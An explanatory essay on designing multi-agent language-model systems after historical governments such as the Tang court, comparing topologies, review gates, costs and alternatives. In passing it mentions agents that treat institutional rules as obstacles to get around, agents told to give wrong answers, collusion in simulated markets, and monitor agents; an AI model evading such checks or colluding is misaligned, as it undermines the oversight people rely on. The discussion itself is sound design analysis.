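# Historical political institutions as design templates for organisations of AI agents

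## What does it mean to model a group of AI agents on a historical institution?

Developers who want several AI programs to work on one task have to decide which program does what, which one checks the others and which has the final say. Some developers borrow the answer from past governments. Edict, an open-source project from China, models its programs on the Three Departments and Six Ministries, the central administration of Tang dynasty China (618–907). Suppose a user asks for this week's report on an engineering team. A program called the Crown Prince separates real orders from small talk and passes the request on. The Secretariat drafts a plan, and the Chancellery reviews it and may veto it, in which case the Secretariat has to plan again. Once a plan passes, the Department of State Affairs hands the work to specialist programs in finance and documentation. The report then goes back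 to the user, who plays the emperor. *Edict · Multi-Agent Orchestration*, the introduction to the project's code, describes this design.

### The parts of such a system

Each of these programs is a language-model agent. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that runs the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents more briefly as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". For the weekly report, the finance agent might open a folder of invoices, notice that one is missing, search for it elsewhere, add up the total and stop.

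A multi-agent system is several agents working on a shared task. The agents are often copies of one model, and role prompts make one copy a planner and another a reviewer. A role prompt is a set of standing instructions that gives an agent its office, manner and limits. Edict keeps these prompts in files called SOUL.md, and *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026), which compares agent versions of seven historical governments, calls them "soul prompts". A reviewer's prompt for the weekly report might read roughly: "You are the Chancellery. Check that the plan covers spending, finished work and open faults. Approve or reject it, and give a reason. Do not write the plan yourself." A model can fail to follow such instructions, so designers put some limits in the software instead. Edict's program, for example, enforces a table of which office may send messages to which,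 whatever the agents write.

Topology is the pattern of who passes work or messages to whom, and in what order. The weekly report goes from Crown Prince to planner to reviewer to dispatcher, and then to two ministries. The reviewer can also send a plan back to the planner. If a designer removed that link but left every role prompt unchanged, the reviewer would have no way to return a rejected plan. Fei and colleagues sort topologies into four patterns. In a pipeline, each stage hands its result to the next with no review. A gated pipeline adds a review stage that can send work back, as in Edict. In an autonomous cluster, a coordinator assigns parts of the task to the finance and documentation agents, which work at the same time, and then collects the results. In the consensus pattern, one agent proposes a draft report and several others vote on it in parallel.

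A gate is a stage at which a reviewing agent approves or rejects work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the cycle without using historical terms. One agent produces something, and a second checks it against criteria and either accepts it or returns it with feedback for revision. This repeats until the work passes or the agents reach a maximum number of attempts. For example, if the plan for the weekly report leaves out open faults, the reviewer sends it back for that reason, the planner adds them, and the second version passes. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good will approve almost anything. So the word "veto" in a role prompt does very little by itself, and most of the gate's value comes from the list of things to check.

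An institution is a lasting set of rules, offices and enforcement that shapes how people act together. *CivAgent Series (VII)* (2026) is the last in a series of articles about a project that offers 57 historical states as ready-made agent set-ups. It borrows its account of institutions from the economist Douglass North and matches North's three components to three files. Informal norms go into the role prompt, and formal rules go into a file of offices and powers. Enforcement, which in a society means courts and police, goes into a settings file that controls who may communicate and what happens when an agent takes too long. On this view, something like an institution produces the weekly report if the rule against unreviewed plans still holds next week, when a different model is the reviewer. The match seems weakest for enforcement. A settings file can block a message or cut off a slow agent,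 but a court can also punish, and people who expect punishment behave differently beforehand.

Modelling a group of AI agents on a historical institution means turning the institution into a specification that software can run. The specification consists of role prompts, a topology and perhaps some gates. The usual word for this step is translation.

### Why use several agents, and what do they cost?

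A single agent could write the weekly report. One reason to use several is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that every file an agent reads and every tangent it explores stays in that window, which slows its responses and raises the cost. A subagent, which the main agent starts for one piece of work, can read fifty invoices in its own window and return only a table. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, considers this saving of context the main value of subagents. He warns against splitting work among dozens of specialists, since the main agent can review its own output if it has room left in its window. This warning counts against a design with a ministry for every kind of expertise.

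Another reason is speed. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line, which dozens of agents had written in eleven days. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that a team of 1,000 agents did the job in 30 hours in November, with one agent in charge of the other 999 and no human directing them. That is almost nine times as fast, but parallel work may not account for all of the gain, because the larger team also ran on a newer model, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

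In the September run, the early agents lost track of the project as it grew, and their attempts contributed only about 7% of the finished code, excluding boilerplate, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Things improved when the researchers moved the agents to a platform with a shared graph of the theorems, showing which were already proved and which still lacked a prerequisite. So large groups of agents do have a serious coordination problem, but in this case the researchers addressed it with the shared graph, without needing a Chancellery.

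Of the reasons to use several agents, separation of duties comes closest to politics. Fei and colleagues argue that a single agent that holds the information, makes the decisions and carries them out is hard to oversee and recovers badly from failure. With several agents, a designer can let the finance agent read the accounts but not send email, and let the dispatcher send email without seeing the accounts.

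All this uses tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go into giving several agents the same background, sending messages between them and writing summaries at each handover. According to older Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or a little under four times as many as the single agent. The ratio varied more widely in the comparison by Fei and colleagues, where the Tang-style system used about as many tokens per task as a single agent on one model, ten times as many on another and some 22 times as many on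 a third.

Several agents can also be slower than one. Anthropic points out that subagents that run one after another use more tokens without being any faster. Each rejection at a gate also adds another round of planning and review. If the planner cannot satisfy the reviewer, the two repeat this cycle until they run out of allowed steps, a failure known as a gate loop. Anthropic recommends a cap on the number of attempts and a fallback, such as asking a human or returning the best attempt with caveats.

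Details also tend to drop out when findings pass through a coordinator several times, so a report can be wrong even when every agent has followed its instructions. For example, the finance agent may notice that one invoice is in dispute but report only the total to the dispatcher, and the documentation agent may then present that total as settled.

Practitioners have, if anything, come to favour smaller groups for ordinary work. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. A historical design therefore has to outperform a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent given the same tasks, because outperforming a badly organised group would not show much.

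### Four things the analogy can mean

Someone who calls a system of AI agents a Tang court may be making any of four claims: that history supplies names, that it supplies ideas to test, that the system works by the same mechanism as the institution, or that the institution's record is evidence that the system will work. People easily shift from one claim to another. The following sections test the claims about mechanism and record, which need much more support than the other two.

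Borrowing names from history is hard to object to. "Chancellery" is a memorable label for a reviewer, and using it doesn't imply a view about the Tang. A rival project, *Three Departments & Six Ministries ✖️ OpenClaw*, also has a corporate edition in which the user becomes a chief executive, which suggests that the imperial names can be replaced fairly easily. The name could still affect how a model reviews, because the model's training text probably included material about the Chancellery. A developer could test this by changing only the names and running the same tasks again.

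Fei and colleagues mostly use historical institutions as a source of ideas. They treat them as templates, "not as literal equivalents" of agent systems, and draw hypotheses from them. Their hypothesis about review is that a gate helps agents complete tasks when the model can meet the gate's criteria, and risks runaway revision when it cannot. This would be just as true or false if the idea had come from a car factory or a novel instead of the Tang court. To find out, someone has to make the hypothesis specific enough that an experiment could disprove it, and then run the experiment. But the paper also calls these templates "historically tested", which suggests that their historical record is some evidence that they work.

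Edict's developers make a stronger claim, that their design "isn't a cute metaphor" but "real separation of powers for AI". This is a claim about mechanism, and supporting it would require explaining why review caught mistakes at the Tang court and then showing that the same cause operates among the agents. Review presumably worked partly because the reviewing official could know things the drafter did not, and had a separate career and reputation to protect. Those would be enabling conditions, things that had to be true of the people or the setting for the mechanism to work. A planner and a reviewer copied from one model may not meet them. If the planner overlooks that the week's figures stop on Thursday, the reviewer may well overlook it too, and review would then fail to catch these correlated errors even though the organisation chart matched the Tang one.

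A good test score would not settle the matter either. A gated system might do better only because the planner got a second attempt, and in that case simply telling the planner to try again would have worked as well as a Chancellery.

Developers make the claim about the record when they cite how long an institution lasted. Edict's developers describe their model as the system that ran China for 1,400 years. *CivAgent Series (VII)* counts about 300 years for the Tang arrangement and 1,100 for the Venetian Republic, and treats such spans as validation. It concludes from Venice that long-running software should sacrifice efficiency rather than cut back on review. It leaves measurement on standard AI tasks to future work, so for now it relies on longevity in place of those measurements.

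That inference holds only if the institution lasted as long as its admirers think, the feature they copy made it last, and the same cause would work in software. Even the length is doubtful. In *OpenClaw Emperors*, JingYu (2026) traces the three departments to the Sui dynasty, which began in 581, and notes that autocratic Ming and Qing rulers dismantled them and took away the bureaucracy's veto. The Ming began in 1368, so the reviewing office lasted closer to 800 years than 1,400. It is even harder to show that the copied feature was the cause, since a dynasty can survive because of its army or its harvests while its paperwork is full of mistakes.

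JingYu also uses the same history to make a more pessimistic prediction, that users will tire of a Chancellery that spends their money on rejections and will rewrite its prompt until the rejections stop. This prediction is also an argument from the historical record, and its pessimism doesn't make it stronger, but it would be easy to check by looking at how users have changed the prompt after a few months.

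## Why look to political history rather than to firms, theory or automatic search?

A developer who needs a division of labour for AI agents can borrow one from a past government, such as the Tang court, but there are other sources. Companies have procedures for building products, sociologists have theories about what holds a group together, and a search algorithm can try out many arrangements without drawing on history. The argument for starting with past governments rests on an idea from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon.

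In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that no decision-maker in an organisation can know all the options, foresee all the consequences and weigh them all, a limit he later called bounded rationality. People cope by settling for an option that is good enough, and organisations help by reducing what each person has to think about. A clerk who checks travel claims against a list of allowed expenses doesn't need to understand the budget, because someone used the budget to write the list.

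Fei and colleagues argue that language-model agents are in the same position. An agent has limited context, sees only part of what the rest of the system is doing and can reason only so far before it has to act. A group of agents therefore needs some arrangement for who proposes, who reviews, who does the work and how errors get corrected. Past societies arrived at many different ones.

Agents do seem to need structure, but bounded rationality is a reason to study any organisation, including a modern company. Much of the research that Fei and colleagues cite for the importance of structure is about firms. For example, Joan Woodward's *Industrial Organization* (1965), a study of manufacturers in south Essex, found that successful firms had different structures depending on whether they made single items, large batches or a continuous flow of product. Fei and colleagues draw a similar lesson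 from history, that no political form is best everywhere. Someone who accepts all this still needs a reason to study political institutions such as the Tang court rather than firms.

### Three reasons to prefer states to companies

The developer of CivAgent, the project with 57 historical states, gives three reasons to look to political history rather than to firms. Management researchers mostly study the 200 years or so since the Industrial Revolution, while political history covers more than 6,000, from Sumerian cities around 4500 BC to the European Union. Management researchers also concentrate on successful companies, while historians have detailed accounts of collapses, such as those of the Qin dynasty and Poland. Finally, states went through war, famine, rebellion and plague, which business schools rarely discuss. AI systems may face emergencies of their own, such as a flood of simultaneous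 requests, a failure that spreads from one part to the next, or an attack.

The longer time span of political history is of limited use because the early evidence is poor and many later cases are related. Writing appeared in Sumer more than a thousand years after 4500 BC, so nobody knows who reviewed whose orders in the first cities. CivAgent also includes a five-agent version of the Xia dynasty (about 2070 to 1600 BC), although no written records of it survive from that period and some historians doubt that it existed. Many of the better-documented cases aren't independent. For example, the Tang took over its three departments from the Sui. Management researchers cover a shorter period but far more organisations, and they can watch people at work, interview them and count their mistakes. Someone designing a review step may therefore learn more from a well-studied hospital than from a poorly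 recorded empire.

The point about failure is stronger, though it is unfair to management studies. Since the 1970s, sociologists following Michael Hannan and John Freeman have tracked whole populations of organisations, including the ones that closed. Accounts of fallen states are also biased. Much of what people know about the Qin comes from Sima Qian, who wrote under the Han, the dynasty that replaced it. It is also hard to tell which cause brought a state down. CivAgent's developer blames the end of Poland on the liberum veto, which let any single member of parliament block a decision, but Poland also had three much stronger neighbours.

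History offers examples of failures that followed a recognisable change in the rules. CivAgent's developer describes how the first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor and managed the six ministries directly. This produced far more information than one ruler could handle, and the court later created a Grand Secretariat to help. A designer can test this by removing the coordinator from an agent system, sending every ministry's reports to one agent, and seeing whether that agent's decisions get worse as ministries are added.

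Modern organisations face extreme conditions too. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts, for example, studied how crews on aircraft carriers land planes with few accidents. A famine in a state has little in common with a flood of requests to an agent system, except that both are emergencies. Deliberate attack is a closer match, since states and agent systems can both have members who lie. But computer scientists already have a theory of that problem, which takes only its story from history. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how loyal generals can agree on a plan when traitors among them send conflicting messages. They proved that if the generals can't sign their messages, agreement can be guaranteed only when more than two thirds of them are loyal.

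These reasons support using political history as an extra source of cases, especially of failures, but they don't make it a better source than firms.

### Earlier agents that borrowed human organisation

Computer scientists borrowed from human organisations long before language models. In *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems* (1981), Mark Fox treated a set of cooperating programs as if it were a human organisation, and used organisation theory to ask how a task's complexity and uncertainty should affect the way designers divide and control the work.

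In 2004, *A Survey of Multi-Agent Organizational Paradigms*, by Bryan Horling and Victor Lesser, described the strengths and weaknesses of hierarchies, teams, coalitions, federations, markets and several other forms, and concluded that none of them suits every situation. Their survey weakens one of CivAgent's arguments. Its developer cites a 2018 survey by Dorri and colleagues for the view that most research assumes either a central coordinator or a network of equals, which leaves a large unexplored space in between. Most systems may have used one of those two structures, but designers already had descriptions of forms in between, such as federations, to work from.

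The agents in this older research were mostly programs with hand-written rules or planning algorithms. A program that planned routes could only plan routes, so the designer's first job was to match tasks to the programs that could do them. CivAgent's developer points out that language models change this, because the same model can write code, review it and translate its documentation. Designers can therefore no longer divide roles by ability and need another basis for doing so.

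The most careful translation of real institutions in this period came from Jeremy Pitt and colleagues, who based it on the research of political economist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water. Some had kept their resource going for centuries, and others had failed. Ostrom drew eight principles from the comparison, such as clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in making the rules, monitoring, and penalties that rise with repeated offences.

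Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wrote several of Ostrom's principles as logical rules in *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions* (2012). They used the event calculus, a formal language for working out what is true after a series of events. For example, taking more than its share changes an agent's standing, and further offences can lead to its expulsion. A computer can run such rules directly. In the simulations, simple agents repeatedly contributed to a common pool and drew from it, and some cheated. The more of the principles an institution had, the more likely it was to keep its members and preserve the resource.

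The researchers chose how often their agents cheated, so the result shows that the rules can work against that kind of cheating, but not whether they would restrain a language model. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which Fei and colleagues cite, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave language-model agents a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. Most models of the time used it up, and they did worse when they couldn't talk to each other. Still, the 2012 study is a good example of how to use history. Ostrom compared successes with failures before proposing a rule, and Pitt and colleagues then varied which rules were in force. None of the projects that copy a whole dynasty at once can show which parts of it produce the results.

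### Can a bureaucracy be wiser than its members?

AI safety researchers have argued over whether a bureaucracy of many limited reasoners can reach much better judgements than any one of its members. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), Paul Christiano imagined a person who has to answer a hard question in limited time but can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, each of which can do the same. (HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.) To judge whether a bridge is safe, the person might ask one copy about the steel and another about the wind, and the second might ask a third for local weather records.

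In practice, AI models would take the place of the copies. A person who can consult several models should give better answers than a person alone, and developers can train a new model to imitate those answers. The person then consults copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that the models become very capable while their judgement still derives from the person's.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, objected in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022) that human organisations already give people plenty of experience with such structures, and that they are bad at dividing hard problems. Someone has to identify the parts of a problem before assigning them, and for a hard problem that may be most of the work. If the person asking about the bridge has never heard of resonance, they won't ask any copy about it, and the copies won't have heard of it either.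 Wentworth also pointed to trials by the research organisation Ought, in which programmers each worked on a problem for a short time before handing it to the next person, with poor results.

Defenders of Christiano's approach can answer that companies fail partly for reasons that don't apply to copies. Employees protect their careers and compete for budgets, whereas copies of one person have the same aims. Copies are also cheap enough for one person to ask them thousands of small questions, which no company could afford to do with its staff. And the structure doesn't have to outperform a good company, as long as it judges a model's work well enough to train the next one. These are good replies to complaints about motivation or cost, but they do less to answer Wentworth's complaint that it is hard to find the parts to divide a problem into.

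The experiments don't settle the question, because they mostly use problems with known parts. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the training method in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018) on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned to solve them without seeing correct answers, but the human expert was replaced by a short program with the method for splitting each task built in. The agents that wrote the checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a much harder job, but mathematicians had already found the proof, so its parts were known too.

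Wentworth's objection matters for anyone who cites the Tang dynasty as evidence. If we can use the record of human organisations to predict how agents will perform, then the familiar failures of bureaucracies at hard problems count as evidence too. The objection also shows a gap in the court designs. Edict gives its Secretariat the job of dividing a command into parts, but the Secretariat still has to find a good division by itself.

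### Company procedures, social theory and search

A design based on company procedures existed well before the AI courts. *MetaGPT* (Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives agents roles from a software company, including product manager, architect, engineer and tester. The agents pass each other standard documents instead of chatting, so the engineer receives a specification with defined interfaces, much as a human engineer would. In the paper's tests, adding roles made the software run more reliably with fewer human corrections, but cost somewhat more.

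It is hard to say what the Tang court adds to this. Edict's developers present mandatory review as its main advantage over other agent frameworks, but they explain it by comparing those frameworks to "a company with no QA department", so a company would have supplied the same idea. Edict's rival, AI Court, has a corporate edition with the same architecture, in which the code-writing Ministry of War becomes the chief technology officer.

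History might add more where an organisation's members can't be trusted. MetaGPT's procedures are for colleagues who all want the product to work, whereas many governments had officials whose job was to watch other officials. Fei and colleagues' Qin-Han system has such an observer, named after the imperial censors, which reads the record of each step and can issue warnings or force a decision. But companies have auditors, so even here a designer could get the idea without studying history.

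Sociological theory starts from a list of what any society needs. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) uses the list of Talcott Parsons, a twentieth-century American sociologist who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Dividing each function into four again gives sixteen institutions, such as courts, schools and bodies that allocate capital. The paper addresses a different setting from Edict's, in which agents belonging to many different owners meet on the internet with no coordinator in charge. Its main example is the set of services around OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run their own AI agents. These services include Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of which were active during one study.

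Ruan checked this ecosystem for 64 features, four for each institution, and found at most 19% of them. But the score measures distance from Parsons's theory, and an agent society might work well without some of the features. Ruan chose Parsons over Ostrom and North because Parsons's theory offers a more systematic checklist, and calls the mapping an organising heuristic rather than "a falsifiable empirical claim". Ruan also accepts that some agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, so someone would have to design enforcement separately.

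History could provide cases to test the checklist against. Ruan says that the case for all sixteen institutions would be weakened if an agent ecosystem kept cooperating and stayed aligned with human values with fewer than eight of them. Agent ecosystems are too young for that test to mean much yet, but historians could try a version of it now by looking for states that lasted a long time without several of the sixteen.

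Automatic search needs no account of society. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) treats agents as points in a network and gives every possible connection a probability. The program samples a network, runs it on some tasks, raises the probability of connections that appear in successful runs, and repeats. In one experiment the researchers told some agents to give wrong answers, and the search learned to disconnect them without anyone designing an office to catch them. *G-Designer* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to propose connections for each task, which reduced token use by up to 95% on a set of programming problems.

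Automatic search is probably the strongest alternative to political history as a source of designs, since it improves a design by testing it. Fei and colleagues object that such methods usually adjust the connections among similar agents and test the result on one model, so the network they find may not suit another model or another kind of task. Search also requires a score, which is easy to get for programming problems but hard for a weekly report. A program that searches over connections won't discover a rule outside its options, such as a limit on how long an agent may hold an office. History could supply such rules for the search to try.

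It is an open question whether political history would supply good designs. Fei and colleagues say that history offers designs that "would be difficult to discover through ad-hoc engineering", but their comparison didn't include a network found by automatic search. Automatic search is a stronger alternative than ad hoc engineering, so outperforming ad hoc designs would not show that historical models such as the Tang dynasty's institutions are needed.

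### How the 2026 projects appeared

The AI courts grew out of the craze for OpenClaw, which became public in late 2025. By March 2026, JingYu reports, scalpers in China were charging 1,000 yuan to install it, and the technology company Tencent was installing it for free in a public square in Shenzhen. According to JingYu, developers turned to the Tang for a stricter structure because agents left to chat freely exchange endless pleasantries and agree with each other without producing anything. The craze probably helped too, since a court was an attractive thing to build with a program that many people were already installing.

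AI Court came first. Its developer, wanikua, published the code on 22 February 2026, two days after the earliest promotional posts. A later version of the project's introduction gives the year as 2025, but that must be a mistake, since OpenClaw was not yet available then. Wanikua describes the design as modelled on the three departments of the Ming, although Ming rulers dismantled those departments. In AI Court, the Chancellery is the software that routes messages and checks permissions. It does no reviewing in the usual sense, and users give orders to the ministries directly.

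Edict followed AI Court about 21 hours later, according to wanikua, who accuses Edict's developers of copying. AI Court's *Three Departments & Six Ministries ✖️ OpenClaw* alleges that all fifteen core design decisions are the same. Some of the similarities are weak evidence of copying, because OpenClaw loads a SOUL.md file for each agent, so any two projects built on it would probably have one. An important difference is that Edict's Chancellery is a separate agent with a veto. Edict became much more popular, with 15,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 April, according to Star History's *cft0808/edict* (2026). AI Court had about 2,600 when it was two months old, according to SourcePulse's *danghuangshang*. Users give stars to projects that interest them, so these figures are poor evidence of how well either court works.

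Another developer, L4ntern0, built a version called oh-my-tang with different software tools. CivAgent's developer thanks both wanikua and L4ntern0, so oh-my-tang already existed when the CivAgent series ended, but it is unclear whether it came before or after Edict. CivAgent began as an extension of AI Court. According to its *Credits & Attribution*, the maintainer is a data professional and part-time history undergraduate who kept wanikua's Tang set-up unchanged and added the other dynasties and 37 states from the rest of the world.

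In April 2026 Fei and colleagues published the first controlled comparison. They ran seven institutions and a single-agent baseline through the same program, on the same three models and two sets of tasks.

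## How is an institution turned into a working agent system?

Fei and colleagues had to write all seven governments in the same format so that one program could run them. Their framework, SocialSystemArena, does this in four steps.

The designer starts by picking out a principle, something the institution did well, and turns it into a hypothesis about agents. In Edo-period Japan (1603–1868), for example, feudal domains largely ran their own affairs under the shogun. The principle is that independent units work in parallel. The hypothesis is that agents organised this way get more done in a given time because they don't wait for each other, but that they coordinate less well. For Athens, the hypothesis is that voting makes decisions more reliable but may not be worth the overhead in a small group. For governments that pass work down a chain of offices, the hypothesis is that a longer chain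 improves the result, though each extra office adds less than the one before.

The designer then works out from historical sources who passed information to whom, and matches that flow to one of four patterns. Next, the designer gives each office a role the program recognises, so the Tang Secretariat becomes a planner and the Chancellery a gatekeeper. Finally, the designer writes the role prompts, including the required answer format.

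Choosing the principle and the topology takes most of the historical judgement, and the rest is closer to ordinary programming. For example, treating the Chancellery's veto as the principle of Tang government leaves out the examinations, the army and the emperor's relatives, and a historian might well object.

### The specification

The result is what Fei and colleagues call a governance specification, G = (P, A, S, T, F):

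- P is the pattern: pipeline, gated pipeline, autonomous cluster or consensus.
- A is the set of agents. Each has a role from a fixed list, such as planner, gatekeeper or executor, and a role prompt.
- S is the sequence of stages. Each stage belongs to one agent or to a group that acts together, except the last, which is simply the end of the task.
- T is the transition function, which gives the next stage for each stage and decision. In symbols, T: S × D → S, where D is the set of decisions that agents can return, such as "next", "approve" or "reject". In the Tang system, T(Chancellery, reject) = Secretariat.
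- F is the set of features, optional additions that a designer can attach to any pattern, such as an agent that watches the others.

Long before language models, computer scientists defined agents' roles, permitted messages and transitions separately from the agents' inner workings. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, traces this approach to the "electronic institutions" of the early 2000s.

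The pattern limits what T can contain. Each stage in a pipeline has only one possible decision, "next", and a gate has two, "approve" and "reject". An autonomous cluster reports success only if every required unit succeeded. In the consensus pattern, the designer chooses whether to count votes by majority, weight or unanimity. A validator checks that the stages fit the pattern before anything runs.

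A design can still mix patterns. The Tang system is a gated pipeline, but its six ministries work in parallel like a cluster, so it has ten agents but only six stages.

| Institution | Pattern | Stages | Agents | Gates | Gate density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | pipeline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qin-Han China | pipeline | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | pipeline | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
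| Mongol Empire | pipeline | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tang China | gated pipeline | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.17 |
| United States | gated pipeline | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Edo Japan | autonomous cluster | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Athens | consensus | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Gate density is the number of gates divided by the number of stages, counting the end as a stage. The Tang system has one gate in six stages, so its gate density is about 0.17. Fei and colleagues use gate density to measure how much of an organisation reviews work instead of doing it, and to predict how much overhead review will add.

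Gate density is a crude measure because it ignores what happens after a rejection. In the Tang system a rejected plan goes back for revision, while in the American system a rejection ends the task. Only the Tang system can therefore get stuck in a gate loop, although its gate density is less than a third of the American figure. The measure also counts only the stages that the designer labels as gates, so it leaves out seven Athenian voters who can defeat a proposal.

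Fei and colleagues keep the program and the model the same in their comparison and describe G as the only variable. But replacing the Tang with Athens can change all five parts of G at once, so a difference in scores could come from the topology, the wording of the prompts or the number of agents.

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, made a much narrower change to a simulated mining settlement. Its tribunal had to work out why mine faces had collapsed, and it often blamed innocent people when the real cause was sabotage. The researchers added one rule requiring each danger sign to keep its previous reading alongside the new one, so the tribunal could see that a face had become dangerous overnight and examine it more closely. False accusations fell from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts. A similar test of the Tang system would keep every prompt and remove only the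 link from the Chancellery back to the Secretariat.

### How the program runs it

The program handles one stage at a time. If the current stage is the end, it marks the task as done and stops. Otherwise it gathers the information the agent needs and calls the agent, or calls all the voters or ministries at once. It extracts the decision from the reply, looks up the next stage in T, adds the decision to the task's history and moves on. Features can act just before and after each call. All of this counts as one step, even if it involves six ministries. If the program reaches its step limit, which was 32 in the comparison by Fei and colleagues, it stops with the task unfinished.

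The text that an agent receives has four layers, in order: the role prompt, the state and history of the task, a description of the tools available at that stage, and instructions on the form of the answer. Because the role prompt is separate from the rest, a designer can reuse the same Chancellery in a different organisation. The form of the answer matters because the program chooses the next stage from the decision alone. A gatekeeper, for example, has to return "approve" or "reject", and if it writes a page of doubts and then "approve", the plan goes ahead.

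There are six features:

- A monitor is an observer like the censor in the Qin-Han system. The Edo system has one too.
- Shared state is a common notebook that all the agents can use.
- A system protocol adds the same rules, such as a spending limit, to every agent's instructions.
- An emergency handler switches to a fallback when a tool fails or an agent takes too long.
- Human confirmation pauses the task until a person responds.
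- A loop guard counts rejections and forces approval after a set number in a row.

In the comparison, one model's Chancellery rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and most of that model's tasks hit the step limit. The loop guard must therefore have been off or set too high to have an effect. Turning it on might not have helped, because it approves the plans that the reviewer keeps rejecting.

### How CivAgent does it

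CivAgent covers many more governments with much less machinery. Its developer, LeoLin990405 (2026), claims that no system can fully achieve efficient execution, prevention of errors and broad participation together, and presents the 57 states as different answers to this trade-off. The three goals are adapted from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's state capacity, rule of law and democratic accountability. For example, the Qin were efficient but couldn't correct mistakes, the Song had too many officials and soldiers, and Poland had the liberum veto. However, Fukuyama thought that successful liberal democracies combine all three, so the claim that they conflict needs separate evidence. Researchers could look for it in agent systems by measuring delay, output quality and the range of information that agents contribute.

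LeoLin990405 sorts the states into six modes. In the centralised mode (the Qin, the Soviet Union), one main agent directs all the others. The checks-and-balances mode (the Tang, Venice) works much like a gated pipeline. The federated mode (Persia, the Holy Roman Empire) works much like an autonomous cluster, and the democratic council (Athens, Switzerland) much like the consensus pattern. In the dual-power mode (the Ming, Sparta), two separate chains of agents assess the same proposal. In the theocratic mode (the Shang, ancient Egypt), the highest agent decides without review or a vote.

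Dual power has no equivalent among the four patterns of Fei and colleagues. LeoLin990405 argues that each chain will catch any systematic bias in the other, but correlated errors are a risk here too if both chains run on the same model. The theocratic mode is hard to tell apart from the centralised one as a topology, since both send every decision through a single agent. Each mode comes with advice about when to use it, not with a hypothesis. For example, checks and balances is recommended for code review and other work where errors have serious consequences, and theocracy almost only for emergencies.

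Each state in CivAgent consists of five files. One holds basic facts in machine-readable form, and another is a template for the agents' settings. SOUL.md describes norms and manner, IDENTITY.md contains the organisation chart and the roles, and a README file explains the history. A user can replace the Tang with the Ming by typing one command, which saves the old files, installs the new ones and keeps the user's access keys. LeoLin990405 compares switching states to a political reform, and changing the underlying code to a change of dynasty.

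The table that matches CivAgent to Douglass North's theory puts the formal rules in IDENTITY.md, but another table in the same article puts them in the settings template. The location matters because a ban on contacting the ministries directly can block the message if it is in the settings, whereas in IDENTITY.md it is only an instruction that the model might not follow.

### A worked example: three keys to one chest

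The royal treasuries of Spanish colonial Ecuador kept their money in a strongbox with three different locks. *The Royal Treasuries of the Spanish Empire in America* (Jara and TePaske, 1990) describes how the accountant, the treasurer and a high-ranking official from the local community each held one key, so all three had to be present to open the box. The idea was much older, and *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, by Richard son of Nigel, describes a similar system in the English treasury of the late twelfth century. Each chest had two different locks, two knights held the keys, and the treasurer's seal went over a strap around the chest.

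Suppose a company wants agents to pay its suppliers' invoices in this way. The principle is that nobody can take money out alone. The hypothesis is that three key-holders will let through fewer bad payments than a single agent making the same checks.

Three key-holders catch more bad invoices than one only if their mistakes differ. If each misses one bad invoice in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always make the same mistakes, they will still miss one in ten, and the extra keys will only add expense. Requiring all three approvals can also block more good invoices. If each key-holder wrongly refuses 5% of them, again independently, about 14% will be blocked (1 − 0.95³).

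The company could test the hypothesis on a few hundred invoices, including some duplicates and some with altered bank details, and count the bad payments and wrongful refusals. It should also test a single agent that checks every invoice three times, because any benefit might come from the extra checking rather than the separate keys.

The consensus topology with a unanimity rule fits best, since the officials opened the chest together. Three gates in a row would also work, but the later key-holders would see from the task history that the others had approved, and might go along with them. The system would have seven stages and a gate density of 0.43 with three gates, compared with five stages and a gate density of zero with a vote, although the chest needs three approvals either way.

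| Stage | Who acts | Decision → next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Request | clerk | next → Keys |
| Keys | accountant, treasurer and witness, in parallel | approve (all three) → Payment; reject (any one) → End |
| Payment | treasurer | next → Record |
| Record | accountant | next → End |
| End | nobody | the task stops |

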